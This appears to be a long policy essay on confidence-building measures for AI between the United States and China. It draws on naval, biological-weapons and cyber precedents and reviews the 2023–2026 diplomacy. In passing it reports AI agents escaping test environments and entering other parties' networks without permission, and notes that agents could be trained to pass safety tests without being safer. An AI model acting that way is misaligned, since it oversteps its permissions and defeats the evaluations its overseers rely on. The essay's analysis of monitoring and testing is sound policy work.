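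Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, consider the declarations a promising tool but list several reasons why they have had little effect. Participation is low, with fewer than half the members filing in any year before the 2020s. Other states doubt whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and few people analyse them. Many are also not public, because the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes a declaration only if the state that filed it agrees, according to its *CBM Report Submissions* portal.

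In the worst known case of deception, the Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while running a large secret biological weapons programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments. Anyone who took the filings as a sign of good faith would have been badly wrong.

A false declaration can still be useful to a government that has other information. If a state omits a laboratory and a rival's intelligence service later finds it, the rival can ask about a specific false statement instead of raising a general suspicion. Declarations also let an honest state explain a new high-security laboratory before satellite images of it alarm its neighbours. Both uses depend on people comparing declarations with other evidence, and Shearer and colleagues find that little of this is done.

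No count of incidents exists by which to judge the declarations. Such a count would miss any programme that stayed secret, and states without one may have avoided biological weapons because the weapons are unreliable, widely condemned or less useful to them than other arms. The declarations may have reduced some suspicions, but no figures show that they reduced the number of weapons programmes.

Reform of the convention has been slow. Members were unable to hold substantive discussions at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024, according to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the negotiations. In 2025 a working group discussed measures to strengthen the convention, possibly including legally binding ones, and its chair circulated a draft in July.

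### The pledge on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly support others who did. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes. Unlike the naval agreement, it had no rules detailed enough for an operator to follow. The two governments also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime.

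The most detailed evidence on what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the US security company FireEye. It examined 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected were based in China or supported Chinese state interests. Of these intrusions, 182 affected US organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports FireEye's monthly counts, which fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters, in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), that China seemed to be keeping its word.

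The timing supports only part of that conclusion. Nearly half of the decline had happened by July 2015, two months before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. The pledge can't have started the decline, but it may have helped keep the number low afterwards.

The monthly figures are also hard to interpret. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, FireEye's chart shows 60 to 70 compromises a month in 2014. Five months at that level would exceed the 262 intrusions in the whole study, so the chart must count the same intrusion in every month that it remained active. A company that drives hackers out of its network therefore lowers the count, even if the hackers are trying as hard as before. The chart probably also missed some recent intrusions, because FireEye published its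 report in June 2016 and victims may not yet have noticed intrusions from May. FireEye could see only the networks that its customers and its own sensors covered.

At least four other causes could have contributed to the decline.

| Possible cause | When it happened | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of Chinese military hackers | From February 2013 | Poorly on its own, since the count was still high in April 2014 |
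| US indictment of five Chinese officers | May 2014 | Well, since the decline began around the middle of 2014 |
| Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and campaign against corruption | From late 2012, with a new command for cyber forces in December 2015 | Plausibly, since officers would have had less freedom to hack for private gain |
| Threat of US sanctions | April to September 2015 | Well for the later fall, but hard to separate from the pledge |

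US officials had reason to favour explanations that credited their own policies. In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the indictments to explain the decline. FireEye considered all four causes important. It described the pledge as one point in a series of changes already under way for years, and concluded that Chinese hacking had become less frequent but more focused.

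The theft did not stop. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In one case, hackers collected files on navigational software at a US technology company. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so the intrusion could have been ordinary espionage, which the pledge allowed, or commercial theft, which it banned. FireEye said it often could not tell the two apart without knowing how the hackers used the data.

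In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. US officials accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment. The officers the department had indicted in 2014 belonged to the army, so part of the earlier decline may have come from work moving from soldiers to more careful civilian spies. Any restraint the pledge added seems to have lasted about three years at most.

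### What the better results have in common

The naval agreement has the strongest record of the four. It dealt with a narrow subject, and its reviewers on each side did the same job. They met every year whether or not relations were good, and each navy could see for itself what the other had done. Each of the other three agreements lacked at least one of these features or had it in a weaker form.

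| | Naval agreement | European notices | Biological declarations | Hacking pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Conduct of ships and aircraft near each other | Large exercises and changes in forces | A wide range of research and production | Theft for commercial gain |
| **Counterparts** | Naval officers | Military officers and diplomats | Diplomats and national experts | Leaders, then ministers |
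| **Review** | Every year, by incident | Every year | Regular meetings, but little analysis of the filings | Ministerial talks that lapsed after 2017 |
| **What the other side can see** | Most of the conduct at issue | Large movements, but not their purpose | Whether a state filed, but not what it left out | An intrusion if the victim finds it, but rarely who ordered it |

Four cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and it is easy to find common features once the results are known. The European system had professional counterparts, annual reviews and inspections, but it did not prevent the war in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia intended the kind of attack that the European measures were meant to guard against. The naval agreement was easier to make work because neither navy wanted a collision to start a war, and both gained from rules that made collisions less likely.

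Chai also attributes the naval success partly to low publicity. The agreement was not a treaty, so it avoided a debate in the US Senate, and officers at the private reviews had no audience to impress. This seems to conflict with Fearon's idea that public commitments make leaders more believable, but a navy that can photograph the other side's conduct has less need of voters to punish a broken promise. Publicity matters more when the other side can't check compliance, as with the hacking pledge, though public promises also make mistakes more awkward to admit.

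### Where AI differs

The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked through a chain of command. An admiral who accepted a complaint could order captains to behave differently. Governments have no such control over most of the people who build frontier models and run AI agents.

In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag a cable that the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo says Chinese government vessels were directing the cargo ships. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered them, even if both navies had followed it. FireEye faced a similar difficulty with its 72 groups, which could have included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying degrees of state support.

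AI agents add another difficulty because even the company that runs them may not have intended what they did, as in the Australian and Tencent cases. An agreement like the naval one would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to keep records, report incidents and stop an agent when the government passes on a complaint. The navies of 1972 didn't need such rules because they already had that authority over their ships.

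Much of what matters in AI is also invisible to the other side. When two ships collide, both crews see it and both navies have charts and photographs. Submarines are harder to follow, and Chai found that none of the existing incidents-at-sea agreements covered submerged submarines, although he considered accidents involving them more serious than collisions between surface ships. Rivals may similarly find it easiest to agree on AI conduct they can already see, and leave out some of the most dangerous conduct.

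Developing a new AI model resembles biological research in that both happen indoors and can serve civilian or military purposes. Given the record of the biological declarations, there is little reason to expect much from yearly government lists of AI projects unless someone can check them.

Naval-style rules are better suited to the conduct of agents outside a company's own systems. An agent that enters another country's network leaves traces there, which the victim can log and compare with the logs of the company that ran the agent. Technical staff from the two governments could review each case at regular meetings, as the admirals did with their photographs and charts. But the victim would first have to notice the intrusion, and the company would have to hand over logs that might reveal how its models work.

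## Which measures have been proposed for AI?

An early proposal for AI resembles the 1972 naval agreement in name and subject. In January 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to cover military systems that operate without direct human control, especially in the air and at sea. They expected it to reduce accidental escalation and doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did. When a Soviet destroyer cut across an American ship's path, the American captain could at least assume that someone on the destroyer's bridge had ordered the turn, but a captain who meets an uncrewed boat can't assume that a person ordered its movements.

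Horowitz and Lauren Kahn returned to the subject that October in *The Washington Quarterly*. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) draw on this article in the proceedings of a workshop on CBMs for AI to distinguish three dangers. In an accident, an AI system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, leaders or operators use a system badly and make a tense situation worse. In unintentional conflict, uncertainty about how algorithms will behave makes it harder for states to signal their intentions. An incidents agreement mainly addresses accidents. The other two call for measures that show each side beforehand how the other's systems and commanders are likely to behave.

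### From weapons to general-purpose models

The workshop was the one that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held in 2023. It moved the discussion from weapons to foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. UN talks on autonomous weapons largely pass over such models because they are not obviously weapons, even though an intelligence analyst may rely on one in a crisis. The proceedings list six measures:

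1. Crisis hotlines.
2. Incident sharing.
3. Model, transparency and system cards, which are documents that describe a model's purpose, limits and test results.
4. Content provenance and watermarks, which show where a text, image or recording came from.
5. Collaborative red-teaming, in which people from several organisations probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and table-top exercises, in which they talk through an imagined crisis.
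6. Sharing of datasets and evaluations.

The introduction to the proceedings lists seven measures because it separates red-teaming from table-top exercises. A later passage adds one that is in neither count, which is that states could share their procedures for testing and approving AI systems, or simply name the officials who must approve the most worrying ones.

The 23 named authors worked for four AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face), for Berkeley and its Risk and Security Lab, and for four research organisations (CNAS, CSET, the Institute for Security and Technology, and the Centre for the Governance of AI). None listed a government or a Chinese institution as an employer, and none came from Google or Meta. The author list may not be a full record of attendance, because some participants stayed anonymous and the proceedings mention people from government.

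The companies' influence is evident in several of the measures, which resemble work that developers were already doing. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that some were under development as consumer protections. This overlap makes them easier to adopt, but a rival learns little about a developer's restraint from a document that the developer would have published anyway.

The workshop also left out cyber risks, on the grounds that the subject already had its own legal manuals and UN talks and deserved its own forum. The omission matters more now than it did in 2023, because AI agents accessed other people's computer systems in both the Australian and the Tencent cases.

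### What states said they would accept

UNIDIR asked governments directly about confidence-building measures for AI. Its project began with military AI, and Puscas explained in the framing paper why the same technical fault can have very different consequences. An AI system's mistake in planning a mission may not harm relations between two countries at all, but the result could be much worse if the system steers a drone into a neighbour's airspace when tensions are already high.

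The project's second study broadened its scope to AI in international security generally. Puscas drew up ten suggestions and took them to a closed workshop in May 2024 with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. The delegates scored each suggestion from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and for expected impact. The table gives the average scores for seven of the ten suggestions.

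| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish lessons from testing and evaluating AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Promote track 2 talks between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on high-risk uses of AI and principles for them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how lawyers review AI-enabled weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
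| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

National strategies were the most acceptable option, and they require the least of a government in dealing with a rival. Puscas attributes their high score partly to their being politically easy, and notes elsewhere in the report that they neither open channels between adversaries nor clarify how adversaries would manage an incident. Agreement on high-risk uses scored highest for impact but lower for acceptability, possibly because it implied a politically binding document. Military talks, which committed participants only to talking, scored well on both scales.

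These figures are weak evidence because the gaps are small and the delegates were a selected group. Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. The low score for a new expert group may also reflect fatigue, since small delegations struggle to staff existing meetings. One participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

The delegates also discussed whether they could agree on measures without first defining AI. Some pointed to outer space, where states developed CBMs without defining a space weapon. The comparison is reasonable for broad measures such as regular talks, but less helpful for incident reporting, where each side has to know which events it must report.

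### Limits proposed by US and Chinese experts

The most specific recent proposals came from the track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Its members, including Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, had already written about military AI. They had also written about misuse by non-state groups in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. In September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published separate recommendations, which Reuters covered in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

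Sisson argued that only humans should have authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Besides the military hotline, Jiang proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

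As Baptista and Chen describe them, the proposals would put nuclear command systems off limits to an AI acting alone, but would not clearly forbid a general from ordering an AI-enabled attack on those systems. This makes agreement easier, because neither side has to give up a military option. It also makes a breach hard to prove, because a country whose command network is attacked can't tell from the intrusion itself whether a person on the other side approved it.

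Which systems count as "nuclear" is also uncertain. Jiang (2026) wrote in May that AI further complicates the entanglement of space, cyber and nuclear systems. If one satellite carries messages for both conventional and nuclear forces, an AI agent targeting the conventional messages could cross the red line without anyone intending it.

Other Chinese experts have also made proposals. In the volume that Tsinghua's security centre published in June 2026, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, called for stronger communication channels on major AI incidents, joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing, and CBMs for military AI and cyber stability. Like the American writers, Xiao worries that governments may mistake a system failure for a hostile act.

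Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, is more cautious about the military side. In the same CISS volume, Sun advises the two governments to build on the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024, before starting substantive military talks. They could invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, or extend it to other strategic weapons. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and suggests breaking the use of nuclear weapons into steps and identifying where AI adds risk. This fits Jiang's red lines, which would stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons but would still let it, for instance, sort satellite images. An article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, also urges dialogue and coordination to keep military AI under control.

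These proposals also serve Chinese policy. Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China only as a strategic rival in AI, and Beijing argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. American proposals can likewise favor the United States. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. According to the article, this would turn talks on reducing risk into an arms control negotiation. A measure that both governments can accept will probably have to avoid limiting AI development, just as the naval agreement did not limit the size of the fleets.

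Neither government had publicly endorsed the September proposals when Reuters reported them. Within weeks the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, and by November they were moving forward with it, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* The experts may not have caused the agreement, since Chinese and American writers had been suggesting something similar for years.

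### What each measure would require

The proposals differ in how much they require of each party. The table compares the main types except hotlines, which carry messages but don't determine their content.

| Measure | Who gives what to whom | What the receiver learns | Secret at risk | What could expose a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident sharing** | A developer or armed force sends an account of an accident to its government, a trusted third party or the rival | How a system failed and whether anyone ordered the act | Weaknesses in the system; users' data | The victim's own logs |
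| **Published model documentation** | A developer publishes a model's purpose, limits and test results | What the model can do and where it fails | The level of the model's capabilities | Outside tests of the same version |
| **Marking of AI-made content** | A developer or government attaches a signed record or hidden mark to what it releases | Which system or office produced an item | Which tools a government uses | A signature that doesn't match the content |
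| **Joint red-teaming and table-top exercises** | Experts from both sides probe a model or play through a crisis together | How the other side tests, decides and interprets warnings | Emergency procedures; flaws in the model | Different conduct in a real crisis |
| **Shared datasets and evaluations** | A developer or institute sends another its test questions, scoring rules or results | What the sender tests for and how well its safeguards work | Dangerous knowledge contained in the questions | A repeat of the test on the same model |
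| **Notice of tests** | A government tells its rival when a risky test will run and from which network addresses | Which strange traffic comes from a test | The timing and purpose of the test | Traffic at other times or from other addresses |
| **Agreed limits on use** | Two governments promise each other not to use AI for certain acts | Which acts the other side says it will avoid | Command procedures, if anyone inspects them | Usually only a leak or good intelligence |

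**Incident sharing** has the clearest purpose, but the workshop's participants could not say which events would count as incidents, why a developer would join, or how anyone would ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They suggested treating the discovery of a dangerous new ability separately from large-scale misuse of a model. The public databases of AI incidents that existed in 2023 consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. Participants looked instead to the computer emergency response teams that already handle cyber incidents in many countries. A similar body for AI would also need staff and funding.

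A useful report would also explain what the people involved believed at the time. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted the cruiser's Aegis identification system more than his own judgement. A report that recorded only the machine's error would have left out the commander's misplaced trust in it.

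**Model documentation** can help outsiders interpret strange behaviour later. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish-made drone used in Libya as an autonomous weapon, and experts disagreed about what the drone had done. Published details of its functions might have narrowed the dispute. But outsiders can rarely check such documents. Developers often describe the base model, before safety training, while the public can use only the later version. A rival that wants to exaggerate or understate its military capabilities could do so even more easily.

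**Marking** works in two main ways. A provenance record uses cryptography to tie a file to information about its origin and later edits. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as an unusual sequence of words. Forgers can remove watermarks by rephrasing a text or compressing an image, or add one to a genuine recording to make it look fake. Marks are therefore a poor way to catch an enemy's forgery, but they can protect a government's own messages. A government that signs all its official videos gives its rival a reason to doubt an unsigned one, and it can start without waiting for a treaty or for other developers.

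Some states may not want AI-made content to be easier to trace. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often choose cyber tools because it is hard to prove who used them, and expect AI-made content to tempt states for the same reason.

**Joint exercises** have a large precedent in Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Its participants mostly trust each other already, and where trust is low, even a simulation can be difficult to organise. The proceedings mention track 2 talks as one setting for table-top exercises between competitors. Participants in these talks don't speak for their governments, so they can play through a crisis without revealing an actual war plan.

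**Notice of tests** is the closest counterpart to the European notices of exercises, but it is not among the workshop's measures or UNIDIR's ten. The 2026 cases make it more attractive. If Tencent had told someone beforehand which evaluations it was running and from where, Amap's engineers could have identified the traffic sooner. Notice would not help when an agent unexpectedly leaves its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in Australia. A government could also announce a test as cover for an attack, so the receiver would have to remain free to block the traffic.

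### Exchanging test results without exchanging models

Several of these measures involve evaluations. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what two rivals could gain from a small exchange of this kind. Suppose two governments want to know how often AI agents stray outside the network they have permission to work in. They agree on 400 tasks, each set inside a sealed copy of a computer network with one machine that the agent is told not to access. Each government's testers run the tasks on one of their own country's leading models.

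The two sides first exchange the method: the tasks, the tools the agent may use, the time it has, the exact version of the model, and what counts as straying. Each side then shares a single result. One side reports that its agent entered the forbidden machine in 12 of 400 runs, or 3%. If the runs are a fair sample, the true rate for tasks of this kind is probably between 2% and 5%. Neither side shares its model, its training methods or the records of each run.

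After an intrusion like the imagined one into a Chinese hospital, Washington's claim that an agent had acted on its own would be more plausible if American testers had already reported that agents sometimes do so. A government planning a deliberate intrusion might therefore overstate how often agents do this, to have an excuse ready. A developer that wants to look safe has an incentive to understate it, so the receiver can't assume that a dishonest figure will err in only one direction.

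If the model is available to the public, the receiver can repeat the test. Suppose the receiver finds 40 breaches in 400 runs (10%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two results less than once in 10,000 times. The sender may still have been honest. The public version could have different safeguards, or the receiver could have set up a tool differently. Technical staff would need to compare their setups before anyone made an accusation.

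The possibility of a repeat test makes the report informative. In the earlier example, a government initially put the probability that its rival was sincere at 0.5 and needed about 0.67 to choose restraint. If all 100 sincere rivals and 70 of 100 insincere ones would send a believable figure, receiving one raises the probability to 100/170, or 0.59. If the risk of exposure reduced the number of insincere senders to 40, the probability would rise to 100/140, or 0.71, and the government would choose restraint.

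No such check is possible for an unreleased model, which may be the one that worries the rival most. The developer could also train an agent to pass these 400 tasks without making it any safer in other situations. Using new tasks in each round would reduce that problem, but the parties would have to negotiate them each time.

### Military secrecy

Defence ministries have good reasons to refuse even small exchanges. Shoker and colleagues accept that states avoid agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities, and are even less willing to limit those capabilities without guarantees from their adversaries. They cite a French defence ethics committee that advised continued research on autonomy in weapons, partly because an enemy might develop such weapons first. In the UNIDIR scores, delegates also rated paying to train other countries' weapons reviewers as more acceptable (3.3) than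 publishing how their own reviews work (3.0).

More openness can also be dangerous. The workshop's participants gave the example of sensors good enough to reveal hidden missile submarines. A country that fears losing those submarines in a first strike has more reason to use its missiles early.

The main reply is that research on making models safe is partly separate from research on making them powerful. A model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safeguard. Developers can share work on refusals without revealing what makes their models powerful, and some already publish it. The separation is imperfect, though, because a rival could learn how often a safeguard fails. If it fails in 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of ten attempts will get past it about 65% of the time.

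Procedures are safer to share than results. A defence ministry can publish its minimum standards for testing, or say which office has to approve an autonomous weapon, without describing any weapon. Shoker and colleagues consider the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons a partial example of this. Rivals can learn from the directive what the rules are and whom to ask about them, but not whether officers follow the rules.

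Sun accepts much of the secrecy objection and would begin outside the military, with a shared way of classifying the risks of civilian AI. This is probably easier, but it would delay the proposals about nuclear systems and cyberattacks, which concern the accidents that could do the most harm.

### Tests that teach dangerous skills

An evaluation of whether a model helps people make biological weapons has to include questions about making them, and anyone who receives the questions also learns which steps their writers consider important. Some of this information falls under US export rules on weapons technology, so American developers who share it abroad may break the law. Many avoid this risk by testing models only on information the rules don't control.

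Shoker and colleagues reply that developers can share datasets built from public information, even if some of it is hard to find. They argued in 2023 that a trial would be less risky that year than later, when models might start to discover dangerous compounds themselves. The reply is partly convincing, because a smaller developer without its own experts could use the shared questions to check whether its model refuses them. But collecting scattered facts in one place can help an attacker, and the argument for an early trial weakens as models improve.

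The two sides could instead keep their questions secret and agree only on a specification, such as which topics to cover and how much expertise a question should require. Each would write its own questions and report how often its model refused to answer them. Neither would give the other a list of dangerous steps, but their results might not be comparable, even if both reported a refusal rate of 95%. Sharing the network test for agents is less of a problem, because its tasks can use invented machines with well-known flaws. Rivals could therefore share their full methods for testing whether agents obey instructions, but only specifications and summary results for tests of biological knowledge.

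## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China have adopted very few of these proposals. By early December 2026 they had agreed in writing on a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Bessent had also announced two understandings, one on military decisions and one on "joint guardrails", without publishing a text of either. The talks took three years, and the two governments spent much of that time arguing about computer chips or not discussing AI.

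### Talks under Biden

The official talks began in November 2023, when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about a channel for AI emergencies and had approved a diplomatic effort that began in Geneva in 2024.

The Geneva meeting went badly. Four attendees told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese delegation dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese officials soon turned to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Developers need many of these chips to train and run frontier models, and the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back.

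The newspaper names only one participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department, so this account may come largely from the American side. A Chinese official could reply that it was reasonable to bring up the controls, since Washington wanted to discuss the dangers of AI while restricting China's means of developing it.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials tend to regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found the danger of losing control of AI abstract, because Chinese companies were focused on using AI in industry while American ones raced to match people at any intellectual task. A real accident could change minds in Beijing if the danger had merely seemed abstract, but if officials saw the proposal as a trap, they might only suspect that Washington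 would exploit the accident.

Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed on a statement in Peru in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to the White House's narrower account at the time, the two leaders affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that sorts satellite images for officers watching for missile launches would breach the agreement as the Los Angeles Times describes it, but not as the White House did.

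The statement is believable mainly because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Each would keep the promise whatever the other did, so it probably required little change from either. It specified no office or procedure, and it did not let either government see the other's launch arrangements. Sullivan valued it as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal" after the failure in Geneva.

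### The lapse and the return

The talks then lapsed. Sullivan, who was defending his own policy, says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue them but found the team not particularly interested. The talks planned for September 2026 would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

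Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that US policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. No assurance from Beijing could make restraint attractive to anyone who believes this.

Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that month. One senior official said the channel's form and formality were "yet to be determined".

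Mythos may have worried Beijing because it could threaten Chinese computer networks and because it showed how far ahead American developers were. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", and that leaders of top Chinese laboratories had spoken openly about their shortage of computing power. Beijing would have reason to want a channel if it feared an attack or accident, and to press harder for chips if it feared falling behind.

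After the Beijing summit, the two governments described the result differently. Brookings reports that Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, mentioned only a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI passages that both governments published in September contain no such protocol.

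Trade negotiators also took over most of the coordination from diplomats. Researchers at Fudan University, citing Reuters, said this was because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. The researchers expected the dialogue to focus more on trade and export controls as a result.

### Two accounts of one summit

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese trade delegation led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about trade and mentions AI only in the headline and the last sentence.

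Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue. That description either omits the earlier talks in Geneva or counts only talks held under Trump.

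In public, Trump sounded much less interested. On September 24, before his meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi also proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

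The White House published its list of results late on September 25, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes the American passage on AI. The Chinese version is item seven in the ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China's foreign ministry | What both leave open |
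|---|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | Which systems it covers |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | Who leads it and how often it meets |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | Whether it can decide anything |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" | Place, participants and agenda |
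| **Incident channel** | The two countries agreed to establish one | The same | Its starting date, the offices at each end, what counts as an incident and when a warning is due |

The passages are so alike that officials probably negotiated the wording. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, so they seem to count the New York talks as the first. However, a meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese.

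The two governments had more trouble with what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" and said that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference matters little while both governments mean AI in general. But if officials can't give the same account of an agreement on a name, they may find it harder to agree on what an "incident" is.

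The published channel could also be broader than the one Bessent proposed. Neither text limits it to national security, so it might cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computer systems for no military reason. Neither text sets a deadline for creating the channel.

The Chinese list ends with a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The promise doesn't mention AI, though officials could use a military line to warn about an AI-controlled drone. The text also doesn't specify which of the two channels officials should use if an AI agent enters a military network.

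Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level and military arrangements as an effort to make the relationship more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Regular meetings between officials could outlast the friendship between two leaders. But officials can build up experience together only if the same people keep attending, and neither government named the participants.

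In early November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the closest any official has come to endorsing the exchanges of test methods that experts have proposed, but the September texts contain no such commitment from Beijing. Bessent also said the two countries were still establishing the channel, more than six weeks after they had agreed to it.

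### Shenzhen, in writing and in speech

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for their wider relationship, according to the Chinese readout cited in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Washington had not yet published its own account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries Xinhua's account, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. He had said much the same in Washington two months earlier.

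The account of the military part comes from Bessent, who worded it three ways in a CNBC interview the next day, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

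These versions would permit very different things. If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the drones would break the first version, because choosing each target is a military decision. They would probably comply with the third, because a human launched the operation. Under the second, the answer would depend on whether a single strike counts as a major action.

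VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi's general phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. If the United States accused China of a breach, Chinese officials could deny having accepted the rule, and American officials facing the same charge could choose whichever of Bessent's three versions suited them.

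Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster so that they can act before an adversary does. He warned that without clear rules about which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would be involved in each decision but have little influence on it.

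The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the 2024 Peru statement, which was limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons, one that neither leader would want to delegate. It could affect air defence, drones and cyber operations, where armed forces have real reasons to want speed. A rival would therefore learn more from a credible promise to give up some of that speed. But the understanding is weaker in form than the Peru statement, and it is hard to believe because it is unwritten and has three versions.

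Trump's "joint guardrails" are even less definite. On November 20 he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". NPR found no details about their content, timing or application, in a story KJZZ carried as *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had announced an intention to agree on something later. The announcement still mattered because two months earlier he had opposed any change.

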